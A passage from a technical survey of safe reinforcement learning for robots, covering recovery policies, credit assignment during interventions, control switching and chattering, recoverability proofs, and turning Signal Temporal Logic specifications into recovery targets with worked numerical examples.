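Running a policy is the surest way to find the states it will reach. DAgger runs the learned policy, asks an expert for the right action in each state the policy visits, adds these answers to the training data, and retrains the policy. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes control when it enters an unsafe state.

Hu and colleagues noticed that people who take over from the robot usually continue the task, so their data contain many corrections and few recoveries. In a simulated assembly task, the ratio of recovery to correction fell from about 1:3 in early rounds to 1:10 in later ones. *RaC* therefore gives operators two rules. First, they must move the robot back to a familiar earlier position before completing the current step. Second, the episode must end when they have finished, because the robot would otherwise continue from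 a state it might never have reached by itself.

The argument for backing up is that it's usually easier than finishing the step. A robot can start putting a shirt on a hanger from many acceptable positions, but only a few positions count as having the shirt on the hanger. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can always back out of a failure, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 87.5%.

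With five hours of data, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75.0% on a similar task. The two systems used different robots and networks, so the comparison on the same robot is more informative. In that comparison, *RaC* was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations, and it also outperformed HG-DAgger.

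Hu and colleagues also found that success rates rose with the number of recoveries in successful runs. This doesn't prove that the recoveries caused the increase, because later versions of the policy had also trained on more data of every kind.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of recovery data from that of extra training. On simulated tasks, they collected failures from one policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For each failure in the training set, an annotator marked the interval in which it began, and an operator then took over from ten moments within that interval. This gave 2,320 recoveries for training. The whole collection took 14 hours at the controls and 5.4 hours of annotation.

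They trained one copy of the policy on the recoveries and another, for the same number of updates, on the original demonstrations. The copy trained on recoveries succeeded 29.4 percentage points more often from failures that neither copy had seen. But the extra training lowered its success rate from normal starts by 30 points. Mixing in the original demonstrations reduced that loss to 16.5 points but also lowered the rate of recovery from failures. Under a stricter time limit, the loss with the mixture was almost as large as with recoveries alone, 30.9 points compared with 33.2.

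So the recovery data helped, but training the same network on them damaged the original skill, much as retraining damaged Guan and Li's driving policy. The problem was milder in *EgoRecovery*, where success from normal starts fell from 80% to 70% when the gate was always open. Both results favour a recovery policy that acts only when the system needs it.

Takeover data also underrepresent the hardest states. The operator in *FailPoint-X* succeeded in 88.8% of attempts, and only successful recoveries entered the training data. Some of the hardest states, however, may have been unrecoverable for anyone.

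### *SEVI*: a separate recovery policy learned from people

*SEVI* trains its recovery policy on human demonstrations before the robot starts to practise its task, using 200 demonstrations for the real USB task and 150 for each simulated task. The recovery policy can't practise online because it would have to explore where mistakes do the most harm.

The algorithm first trains the safety critic on recorded failures. On the real robot, a person marks the first moment of failure in each recording, and every later step counts as unsafe. The critic then relabels the recovery demonstrations by giving each step the reward

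r = −Q_risk(s, a).

This favours quick escapes. Suppose an operator's actions have estimated risks of 0.6, 0.3 and then 0. With the paper's discount of 0.95, the total reward is −(0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about −0.89. If the operator hesitates for one step, so that the risks are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the total is about −1.44.

A policy trained only to maximise this reward could exploit the critic's mistakes. For example, no operator jerked the connector sideways at full speed, so the critic has no data on that action and might wrongly rate it as very safe. *SEVI* therefore uses TD3+BC, an algorithm that maximises reward but adds a behaviour-cloning term to keep the policy's actions close to the demonstrated ones. This limits extrapolation, meaning reliance on the critic's estimates for actions outside the data.

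To estimate its own uncertainty as well as the risk, the critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, for each state and action. A logistic function turns m into a risk between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1)).

The value of ν rises with the amount of evidence. If β = 1 and α = 3, the uncertainty is 0.5 for ν = 1 and 0.05 for ν = 10. In the USB task, the recovery policy takes over when the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45, so with ν = 1 it would take over however low the estimated risk was. The researchers chose these thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. They also checked that the uncertainty falls with more data by training critics on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of the robot getting stuck in the same place.

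Uncertainty affects only the decision to switch, not the recovery policy's reward, so the cloning term is the only part of training that discourages the policy from recovering into unfamiliar states.

On the real robot, each method had three practice sessions of three hours, followed by 50 test runs per session. The table compares the USB results given earlier with those of two methods without a recovery policy.

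| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task learning with no recovery | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery policy with an ordinary critic | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery policy with *SEVI*'s critic and uncertainty test | 15 | 83% |

With an ordinary critic, the recovery policy led to only two fewer unsafe events than a penalty, a difference well within the variation between sessions. The uncertainty test also roughly halved the number of unsafe events in each of two manoeuvres, backing away from an unwanted contact and freeing a stuck connector.

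The recovery policy was the same in every version that had one, so these results don't show how much the relabelling or the cloning term contributed, or whether 100 demonstrations would have been enough.

### Learning to undo

A reset policy learns from practice, without human demonstrations. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach et al.) alternates between a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which receives reward for returning to the starting states. For a simulated running robot, returning means standing upright near where it began.

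Before the robot executes a forward action, the reset policy's critic estimates how well a reset would go afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the reset policy takes over, which is called an "early abort". When the reward is 1 for a completed reset and 0 otherwise, the critic estimates the probability of success. The method trains 20 critics and, in most experiments, uses the lowest estimate. If the reset policy still fails after a set number of attempts, the system requests a hard reset, in which a person would put everything back.

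Early aborts also let the reset policy practice from states it can barely recover from. At first it can return only from nearby, so aborts come early. As it improves, the forward policy can go further before an abort, and the next reset starts from a harder state. In one task, the forward policy pulled a peg out of a hole, and the reset policy learned this way to put it back. A policy that always started with the peg outside the hole never learned to insert it.

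On the puck-pushing task, the method earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and ended with a higher reward. Allowing one reset attempt on the puck task reduced hard resets by 64% compared with ordinary training. Allowing four reduced them by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

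All of these results come from simulation. The critic also has to be trained on a dangerous state, or a similar one, before the policy can learn to avoid it, so early failures still happen.

A full reset requires more than a return to safety. If a puck is close to the edge of a table, moving it a few centimetres inwards makes it safe, but a reset has to take it back to its starting position. This takes extra time, and it rules out actions that are harmless but permanent. In a grid with two equally good goals, the reset policy kept the agent away from the one it could not leave. The method assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes, so it doesn't suit irreversible tasks like cracking an egg.

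A reversible action can still be unsafe. A car can break a speed limit and still return to its starting point, so a reset policy trained only to get back there would not detect the violation. A recovery policy needs a reward based on the rule itself.

### When the machine changes

Near-violation data go out of date when a motor wears out or a joint loses power, because the same actions then have different results. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends Recovery RL with meta-learning to reduce the amount of new data needed. Meta-learning trains a network on several versions of a problem so that it can adapt quickly to another.

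Let L_i(ψ) be the error of a safety critic with weights ψ on data from machine i. One training update on that data gives new weights

ψ_i′ = ψ − α∇L_i(ψ),

where α is here the size of the update. Ordinary training on pooled data would look for the ψ with the lowest average L_i(ψ). *MESA* looks for the ψ with the lowest average L_i(ψ_i′), so it judges the weights by how well the critic works after adapting. The recovery policy has no such preparation and simply learns to choose actions that the adapted critic rates as low-risk.

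For a simulated running robot, the training data had about 400,000 steps from each of four versions with different joints disabled. The critic then adapted to a new fault using 40,000 steps. Across the simulated tasks, *MESA* cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods while performing the task about as well. Its advantage over pooled data was small in two navigation tasks, probably because the changes in dynamics there barely affected which actions were safe.

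The runner did nearly as well with 10,000 steps from the new machine as with 40,000, but noticeably worse with fewer than 10,000. Even 10,000 steps is a lot for real hardware. The 40,000 steps came from random movements, and the robot's head was hitting the ground in 2,400 of them. At the same rate, 10,000 steps would include about 600 of these, so a damaged robot would take much more damage before it learned to avoid hitting its head.

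## What goes wrong when two policies share control?

Even a good recovery policy can disrupt the training of the task policy. During an intervention, the robot executes an action that the task policy did not propose, and the learning algorithm must credit the result to either the proposed action or the executed one. The two policies can also push the robot in opposite directions or hand control back and forth so often that the robot makes no progress.

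### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose a robot is at point B, one step from a hole, and its goal is on the far side. It can go forward into the hole, go back to point A, or take a detour that reaches the goal. The only move from A leads to B. Reaching the goal earns 10 and every other move earns 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. The learner stores an estimated value for each action, and its estimate for "forward" starts too high, at 12.

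The task policy proposes "forward", but the recovery policy executes "back". The table shows where the values at B settle under three possible rules, once the robot has tried the two safe moves often enough.

| Action at B | Credit the executed action | Credit the proposed action | Give the rejected action zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (always blocked) | 12 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Back | 9.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
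| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| What the robot proposes | forward, for ever | detour | detour |

As with the robot at the wall, if the learner credits only the executed action, it never corrects its estimate of 12. The error also spreads to "back", because that action leads to A and then to B again, where the learner expects a reward of 12. Crediting the proposed action, as Thananjeyan and colleagues do through relabelling, fixes this.

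The overestimate does not always occur. If "forward" had started below 10, the robot would have chosen the detour under all three rules. *SEVI*, which credits executed actions, may avoid the problem because its task policy also learns from 50 successful demonstrations.

### A value of zero for rejected actions

*RECREG* gives rejected actions a value of zero. Its argument against relabelling is that an immature shield sometimes lets an unsafe action through, and if that action earns a high reward, the task policy can get stuck proposing it. *RECREG* therefore trains the task policy with a "safety-aware Bellman operator", which updates the value of action a in state s as follows:

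- If the shield allows a, the new Q(s, a) is the average of R + γ max Q(s′, a′), as in ordinary RL.
- If the shield rejects a, the new Q(s, a) is 0.

After an override, the algorithm makes both updates, setting the rejected action to zero and learning from the executed one as usual.

This operator is a contraction, like the discounted reach-avoid recursion. After each update, two sets of values differ by at most γ times their previous largest difference for allowed actions, and are equal for rejected ones. The values therefore converge as long as the set of allowed actions stays fixed.

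Those values describe the best safe policy only if rewards are never negative. Suppose each of the robot's moves earns a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds nothing. The detour is then worth −1 and going back is worth −1.9, so the rejected action looks best because its value is 0. The robot proposes "forward", the recovery policy sends it back to A, and it returns to B and proposes "forward" again. The true discounted return of this loop is −10, compared with −1 for the detour.

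Adding 1 to every reward would remove the negative numbers, but then no route would carry a penalty and the robot would have no incentive to finish. A safer fix is to give rejected actions a value below any return the robot could earn, which here means below −10. The contraction argument works for any constant. One of *RECREG*'s test tasks ends with an average return of about −21, so it doesn't meet the condition unless the algorithm shifts the rewards first.

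The set of allowed actions also changes while the backup policy is learning. If the shield rejects a safe action early on, that action's value stays at zero until the robot proposes it again, so the task policy has to keep exploring.

### How interventions bias the policy gradient

The robot at the hole learned values for its actions. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and overrides cause a different problem for them. After each batch of runs, they make actions that led to high returns more likely. The update follows the average of

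(sum over steps of ∇ log π(a | s)) × (return of the run),

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the policy's parameters that would make action a more likely. This average is correct only if the policy chose the actions itself.

If a policy goes forward with probability 0.9 and back with probability 0.1, and one parameter controls its preference for "forward", the gradient term is +0.1 for "forward" and −0.9 for "back". When the policy's own choices are executed, these terms average to 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so if both actions earn the same return, the policy doesn't change on average. If a recovery policy always executes "back", the average is −0.9. Any positive return then pushes the policy towards "back", even if "forward" would have been better. Practical algorithms reduce this error by first subtracting an estimate of the expected return, but those estimates are often poor around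 recoveries.

The standard remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each step by the action's probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. A deterministic recovery policy always picks one action from a continuous range, so it has no probability density to divide by.

*SafeExplorer* solves this by leaving recovery steps out of the sum while still counting their effect on the return. The probability of a run is the product of one factor for each choice and one for each response of the environment. Only the factors for the task policy's choices depend on that policy's parameters, so the recovery policy's factors drop out of the gradient. The resulting gradient is unbiased for the return that the two policies produce together.

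The proof requires a fixed recovery policy and a switch that depends only on the state. It doesn't cover Recovery RL or *SEVI*, where the switch depends on the proposed action, because changing the task policy then changes how often it is overruled. Crediting the proposed action still works with such a switch, since the override is part of how the environment responds.

If the switch depends only on the state, relabelling seems to add noise to the update without biasing it, although *SafeExplorer* describes it as another source of bias. The action the task policy proposes during a recovery has no effect on what follows, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

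### Does the correction reduce falls?

*SafeExplorer* builds the corrected gradient into PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and makes two other changes. The first sets the value of a state where recovery begins. Recovery steps earn no reward, so if recovery succeeds after k steps, this value is γ^k times the value of the state where the task policy resumes. On the simulated four-legged Ant, the average recovery lasts 159 steps. With γ = 0.99, a recovery of that length reduces the later value to 20%, so training favors task policies that avoid recovery.

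The other change is an imitation term, which trains the task policy to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

The table gives the number of falls during training, averaged over ten runs. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, and Go1 is a simulation of a commercial four-legged robot. The two versions with relabelling use the same recovery policy and switch as *SafeExplorer*.

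| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Relabelling and a penalty for each recovery step | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 15 | 866 | 830 |

CPO fell about as rarely as *SafeExplorer* on HalfCheetah and Ant but earned less reward (1,153 on Ant, compared with 2,698 for *SafeExplorer*). On Go1, CPO fell more than twice as often as unprotected PPO.

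Training the recovery policies caused a further 168 falls for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1. With those included, PPO had 21 times as many falls as *SafeExplorer* on HalfCheetah, but only 2 times as many on Ant and 2.8 times as many on Go1. The reduction is larger if several training runs share one recovery policy.

The corrected gradient probably accounts for only part of the improvement. A version that treated recovery actions as the task policy's own had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as the full method but earned competitive or higher reward on HalfCheetah and Go1. Correcting the gradient without the other two changes gave the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah. On Ant, adding the imitation term raised the reward by 2,524, and only the full method reached the target reward in every run. Most of the benefit on Ant seems to come from copying successful recoveries.

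The recovery policy also has to be good enough from the start. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as having none, and the robot failed to learn its task. *SafeExplorer* recommends measuring a recovery policy's success rate before any task training starts.

### When the two policies cancel each other out

Assigning credit correctly doesn't guarantee that the policies will cooperate. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated robot with an obstacle between it and its target. The task policy drives towards the target until the robot enters the zone where the recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy backs it out, the task policy drives it in again, and the robot moves back and forth at the edge of the zone. They call this the "adversarial phenomenon" and found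 that it can persist after both policies have finished learning. If the obstacle is behind the robot, both policies push it towards the target, so recovery speeds up the task.

Their remedy adds an auxiliary reward to the task policy's training:

b(s, a) = α × f(risk) × (a · a_rec).

Here f rises from near 0 in safe states to 1 in risky ones, a_rec is the recovery policy's action, and α sets the strength. The dot product a · a_rec is positive when the actions point the same way and negative when they oppose each other. If the recovery action is to move one unit back, then in a risky state moving one unit forward loses α, moving sideways gets 0, and moving one unit back gains α.

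The task policy therefore has less incentive to drive at the obstacle, but the reward favours backing away over going round it, so the robot may simply retreat if α is too large. Wang and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the recovery action becomes the action with the highest immediate reward in a risky state.

During training, the average ratio of reward to violations was 1.32 without a recovery policy and 2.56 with one. Adding the auxiliary reward raised it only slightly, to about 2.67. That reward was designed to address the robot getting stuck, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened, so it isn't clear how well the remedy works.

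### Chattering

The rule for handing control back can also make control switch too often. Suppose the braking car's recovery policy takes over when the car needs to brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop in time, and returns control as soon as 4 m/s² is enough. The task policy always coasts, as one trained only to brake gently would, and the controller makes ten decisions a second.

At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, the car must brake at exactly 4 m/s² to stop in time. After one step of coasting it needs 4.17 m/s², so the recovery policy brakes at the full 5 m/s². Half a second later the car needs only 3.96 m/s², and the task policy gets control back. After one more step of coasting it needs 4.15 m/s², and the recovery policy takes over again. This rapid switching is called chattering.

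| Recovery starts when the car needs | Recovery ends when | Takeovers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 4 m/s² | it needs 4 m/s² or less | 9 | hits the obstacle at 0.7 m/s |
| more than 4 m/s² | it needs 3 m/s² or less | 4 | hits the obstacle at 0.7 m/s |
| more than 4 m/s² | the car has stopped | 1 | stops 8 m short |

The single threshold causes nine takeovers in less than five seconds, and the car still crashes. The car starts with 10 metres more than it needs to stop. Full braking preserves this margin but never increases it, and each step of coasting reduces it. The nine steps of coasting use 10.05 metres, slightly more than the margin.

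Separate thresholds for starting and ending recovery, like those on Guan and Li's gate, reduce the switching, but they don't prevent the crash here because control still returns to a policy that doesn't brake. Returning control only after the car has stopped prevents the crash, since a car moving toward an obstacle is never safe under a policy that never brakes. With the earlier task policy, which brakes at up to 4 m/s², even the single threshold would work.

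*SEVI* uses the same thresholds to start and end recovery. Early in training, its robot sometimes switched repeatedly between policies near the point of failure, because the task policy kept proposing actions that the critic rejected. Interventions became rarer as the task policy improved. The switching didn't stop the robot from learning, and in one session on the USB task it reached 84% success after 175 minutes. But a robot is most likely to damage something early in training. *SEVI* lists better switching rules as future work.

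### Proving that control returns in time

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) builds two thresholds into a formal requirement for vehicles with a complex main controller and a simpler backup. It classifies the vehicle's situation into four levels, "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad", and the backup takes over when the level drops from "safer" to "safe". A system is recoverable within t steps if it never reaches "bad", even between two measurements, and is always back at "safer" t steps after it was at "safe". Setting the "safer" level well above the "safe" one keeps control from oscillating between the two controllers.

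In one example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The car's safety level depends on its spare distance, which is the distance to the crossing minus the distance needed to stop. The level is "safer" if the spare distance would last at least three seconds at the current speed, "safe" for two to three seconds, "unsafe" for one to two, and "bad" for less than one.

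To prove recoverability, their software replaces the speeds and positions with symbols and searches for any values that break the requirement. If the search finishes without finding any, the requirement holds for every case in the scenario. With steps of a tenth of a second, the software proved that the car can always recover within five steps, but it found a counterexample for four steps.

A hand calculation gives the same answer for the hardest case. A car at 10 m/s on the lower edge of "safe" has 20 metres to spare, and full braking keeps this margin constant. For 20 metres to last three seconds, the car has to slow to 6.7 m/s. At 8 m/s², this takes 0.42 seconds, or between four and five steps.

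The first version of the proof failed because the levels almost merge at very low speeds. The software found a counterexample with a slow car about half a metre from the crossing. The coasting car in the previous example also failed at low speed. Nigam and Talcott fixed the proof by counting a car as "safer" if it is moving very slowly or far away. The revised proof still holds when the sensor misjudges the pedestrian's position by up to 12.5% of the distance, but not by 33%.

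Results were less complete for a car following another on a motorway. If the car in front never brakes harder than 2 m/s², the follower can recover within two steps. If it may brake at 5 m/s², a cautious backup controller failed even with four steps, while one that always braked as hard as possible succeeded in two. The proof for the 5 m/s² case is incomplete because the software couldn't show within an hour that measurements every tenth of a second would catch every dangerous moment.

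### Returning to the boundary again and again

A system can meet Nigam and Talcott's requirement and still never finish its task. The requirement lets the main controller drop to "safe" right after each recovery, as long as the backup controller always restores "safer" in time. The robot that Wang and colleagues describe could move back and forth at its obstacle forever without violating such a requirement.

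With an imperfect recovery policy, each return to the boundary also adds risk. On Ant, 8.7% of interventions fail, so if failures are independent, the chance of getting through ten interventions without a fall is about 40%. This may explain why the relabelling methods fell more often on Ant than PPO did without a recovery policy.

Penalizing interventions discourages the task policy from entering states that trigger recovery, but the penalty needs tuning. In *SafeExplorer*'s tests on Go1, raising the penalty per recovery step from 1 to 3 roughly halved the number of falls, from 4,573 to 2,314. None of the penalties tested made the method work on Ant.

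### Can the task policy manage alone?

A task policy can come to depend on a recovery policy, just as it can on a safety filter. Suppose the recovery policy at the hole takes the detour instead of going back. If the learner credits the proposed action with the reward that follows, "forward" is worth 10, the same as the detour, so training doesn't steer the robot away from proposing it. Fixing the value of rejected actions at zero prevents this, because "forward" then stays below the detour no matter how much reward the recovery policy earns.

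Wang and colleagues tested their trained task policies with the recovery policy switched off. The table gives averages over ten test runs. The two versions of the auxiliary reward use different functions for f.

| Training | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Recovery policy and auxiliary reward, version 1 | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Recovery policy and auxiliary reward, version 2 | 22.6 | 5.8 |

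Training with a recovery policy made the task policy safer even when it ran alone, and the auxiliary reward cut violations by a further 28% to 46%. The auxiliary reward therefore did more to reduce dependence on the recovery policy than to improve results during training. It could not replace the recovery policy during training, because without interventions the task policy learned to be safe only gradually and had more violations in the meantime.

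Imitation had a similar effect in *SafeExplorer*. On Ant with recovery switched off, the full method earned a reward of 3,124 with 90 falls, while the next best version earned 1,215 with 460 falls. On Go1, the task policy earned less reward alone than with recovery available. After 16 million training steps, the recovery policy was still in control about 5% of the time, and *SafeExplorer* treats it as a permanent part of the robot.

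## How is a written specification turned into a target for recovery?

Nigam and Talcott could prove that control returns in time because they had written the requirement in a form software can check. Most rules start out as sentences, such as "stay above 25 metres" or "land soon after a battery warning". Training a recovery policy requires translating these sentences into a region for the system to reach and a number that measures how close the system is to it.

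### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for rules about time. Its simplest statements are conditions that a single state either meets or fails, such as "the altitude is at least 25 metres". Engineers join these conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and add operators that fix when they must hold. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a version for measured quantities such as height and speed, with explicit time limits. It has three main operators, where φ and ψ stand for any conditions:

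- **Always**, G[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b] φ: φ holds at least once in that window.
- **Until**, φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ becomes true at some moment in the window, and φ holds up to then.

The operators can be nested, and their order matters. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) considers a surveillance drone that has to recharge periodically. "Always, for the next ten minutes, eventually within one minute, at the charger" requires the drone to keep coming back. Reversing the operators would require it to reach the charger once and stay there. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses this second order for a parcel drone, which must start hovering within a metre of the delivery point in the first 43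 seconds and then stay there for a second.

### A score for a whole run

Robustness turns an STL formula into a numerical score. For a simple condition, the score is the margin at a given moment, so an altitude of 30 metres satisfies "at least 25 metres" with a robustness of 5. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest. For "φ until ψ", each moment in the window gets the smaller of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score up to then, and the formula's score is the largest of these values.

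Suppose a drone's altitudes over four steps are 30, 27, 22 and 26 metres. Its margins above 25 metres are 5, 2, −3 and 1. "Always above 25 metres" has a robustness of −3, so the flight broke the rule by 3 metres at its worst point. "Eventually above 25 metres" has a robustness of 5.

For "always", this is the same calculation as the safety value V, the best robustness any controller can achieve for "always h ≥ 0" from a given state. STL extends the idea to rules with deadlines, alternatives and sequences.

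### Why a number trains better than a pass or a fail

If three training flights drop to 10, 20 and 24 metres, a pass-or-fail reward gives each of them 0, even though the last one nearly succeeded. Their robustness scores are −15, −5 and −1, which rise as the flights get closer to passing. *GradSTL* (2025) uses robustness as a training loss for this reason, and also computes how the score changes with each variable of the run.

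The minimum still discards a lot. In the flight above, only the altitude of 22 metres affects the score, so training that follows the score's slope would ignore the other three. Many methods therefore use a smooth approximation. A common one, described in *STLCG++* (2025), replaces the maximum of x₁, …, x_N with

(1/τ) log(exp(τx₁) + … + exp(τx_N)),

and handles the minimum by reversing the signs. A larger τ brings the result closer to the true maximum, so engineers usually raise τ during training.

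A smooth score can misclassify whether a run complied. If a drone flies at 24.5 metres for all four steps of a run, the requirement "eventually above 25 metres" has a robustness of −0.5. The smooth score is +0.89 with τ = 1, which wrongly indicates compliance, and −0.36 with τ = 10.

*Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth score that is never higher than the true one, so a positive result guarantees compliance at the sampled moments. The score also ignores values far from the extreme, which saves computation. With a smoothing parameter of 10, the four-step flight scores −4.0, and the influence on that score is 63% for the altitude of 22 metres, 23% for 26, 13% for 27 and none for 30. In a simulation of two robot arms sharing a hand-off zone, planning was up to 27 times faster than with a version of the logarithmic formula that never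 overestimates. After one arm was held up, the controller replanned every half second and needed at most 0.40 seconds each time. It planned the recovery using a known model of the arms rather than learning a policy.

### When one broken rule hides the others

"And" also takes a minimum, so when a system breaks several rules at once, only the worst violation sets the score. Suppose a drone is 15 metres below its altitude floor and 2 metres outside its geofence. The combined score is −15, and it remains −15 if the drone flies back inside the fence but stays 15 metres too low. The policy therefore gets no credit for fixing the geofence violation. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) describes the same effect with time robustness, which measures how far a run could shift in time and still satisfy the formula. One violated subtask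 determines the total, even if the run completes the other.

Dash and colleagues add the scores, so each repair adds to the total. But the total can be positive even when the system violates a requirement. For example, a drone 3 metres too low and 20 metres inside its fence scores −3 + 20 = +17. The total also depends on the units, because a metre of altitude counts as much as a percentage point of battery charge unless the designer rescales them.

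### When the present state is not enough

Suppose a rule requires a drone to land within 3 steps of a battery warning, and the drone can descend 10 metres per step. At 20 metres it needs two steps to land, so it can still comply if the warning sounded one step ago, but not if it sounded two steps ago. The drone's height, speed and battery level may be identical in both cases, so a policy that takes only those values as input can't distinguish them.

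A small automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed rules for moving between them, can store the missing information. It updates once per step, and here it only needs to count down to the deadline. A second warning during the countdown does not change the countdown, because landing by the first deadline also meets the second.

| Automaton state | Next state if the drone has landed | Next state if it hasn't | Altitudes from which it can comply |
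|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | no deadline | 3 steps left if a warning sounds, otherwise no deadline | up to 40 m |
| 3 steps left | no deadline | 2 steps left | up to 30 m |
| 2 steps left | no deadline | 1 step left | up to 20 m |
| 1 step left | no deadline | violated | up to 10 m |
| Violated | violated | violated | none |

The first row rests on the assumption that a warning can sound at any step. A drone at 40 metres can descend to 30 metres by the time the next warning could sound.

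Pairing the drone's state s with the automaton's state q gives a new system, called the product. When the drone moves to s′, the automaton takes as input whether the drone has landed and whether a warning has sounded, and moves to q′. The pair (s, q) contains everything needed to predict compliance, so the rule again reduces to avoiding certain states, namely the pairs in which q is "violated".

The specification-compliant region is therefore a set of pairs. It contains (20 m, 2 steps left) but not (20 m, 1 step left), although the drone hasn't yet broken the rule in either. Safety critics, reach-avoid values and recovery policies work on the product as they would on any other system, as long as they receive q as an input. *RECREG* trains its backup policy on pairs of this kind.

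The product can get large. A deadline of 600 steps needs 602 automaton states, and ten separate rules with five states each have almost ten million combinations. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) adds clocks to the automaton, so the learner receives the elapsed time instead of a separate state for each step. It also takes the reward from the automaton rather than from robustness. A policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In simulated tasks with long time limits, the method learned faster than earlier methods and produced policies that satisfied the formula more often.

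The recovery target is not average robustness, because high scores in some runs can outweigh failures in most of the others. Robustness is negative when a run breaks the specification. A policy that scores +20 in 40% of runs and −1 in the rest averages 7.4, although it breaks the specification more often than not. It would therefore rank above a policy that always scores +2 and never breaks the specification.

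Yüksel and colleagues instead turn a deadline into a margin in seconds, which they enforce from the first training episode. The margin is the time left minus the time needed to reach the target in the worst case. Suppose a robot has 20 seconds to reach a charger 40 metres away. The charger is on a vehicle that may drive away at 1 m/s, so the robot might have to cover 60 metres in that time. If its top speed is 5 m/s and wind can slow it by 1 m/s, it needs up to 15 seconds, which leaves a margin of 5 seconds. The robot can explore until the margin runs out. The calculation assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, which a car or an aeroplane can't.

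### Guarding a controller with an automaton

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), uses pairs of system state and automaton state to guard an unverified controller. The rules are written in Linear Temporal Logic, which describes the order of events without clock times. They must be safety properties, meaning that every violation has a "bad prefix", a finite history that no continuation can fix. A missed deadline is a bad prefix, but "eventually reach the goal", with no deadline, has none because the system might always get there later.

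The designer supplies a backup controller and a set of pairs from which that controller can obey the rule forever. At each step, the software simulates the main controller's planned actions together with the automaton. If the plan leads into the backup controller's set, the system executes the first action and stores the rest. Otherwise, it carries out the remainder of the last approved plan, which leads into the set, and then the backup controller takes over permanently. A system that starts in the set therefore never breaks the rule, provided the model covers every disturbance.

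The test used a one-tenth-scale car and a rule based on the film *Back to the Future*. The car had to be going faster than 2 m/s when it passed a clock tower 2.54 metres from the start. The backup controller could only brake to a stop before the tower, so on the approach its set contained no speed above 1.66 m/s. To pass the tower fast enough, the car had to leave the set. The driver's commands reached the motor a quarter of a second late, which gave the software a short plan to check. The car could leave the set because this plan would take it past the tower at the required speed.

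When the driver switched to an unsafe plan, the car executed the stored plan instead and passed the tower fast enough. Recovery here meant keeping the speed up, because braking at that point could have taken the car past the tower too slowly. The formula is too strict in one respect, because its "until" also requires the car to pass the tower eventually. A car that brakes to a stop never does, so the guarantee covers the weaker rule "do not pass the tower slowly".

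### After the rule has been broken

The automaton can never leave its "violated" state, which is right for a crash but unhelpful for a drone that has dipped below its altitude floor. Once the drone has been at 22 metres, the whole flight can't score above −3 for "always above 25 metres". Climbing back doesn't improve that score, so a policy trained on it isn't rewarded for climbing.

Chen and colleagues write the repair as a formula of its own:

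(not φ) U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

In words, φ may stay broken for at most α seconds, and once it holds again it must go on holding for at least β seconds. They call this resilience. (In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) use the word for the largest disturbance under which a system still satisfies its specification.)

The recovery time t_rec is how long φ stays broken, and the durability t_dur is how long φ then holds. A recovery's score is the pair (α − t_rec, t_dur − β). If a drone's altitudes, one per second, are 22, 24, 26, 27, 26 and 24 metres, then t_rec is 2 seconds and t_dur is 3. With α = 3 and β = 2, the score is (1, 1), so the drone recovered one second before the deadline and then complied for one second longer than required.

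Only the first return counts. A car that briefly re-enters its lane, leaves again and then returns to stay would satisfy the simpler formula "eventually, always in the lane", but not this one.

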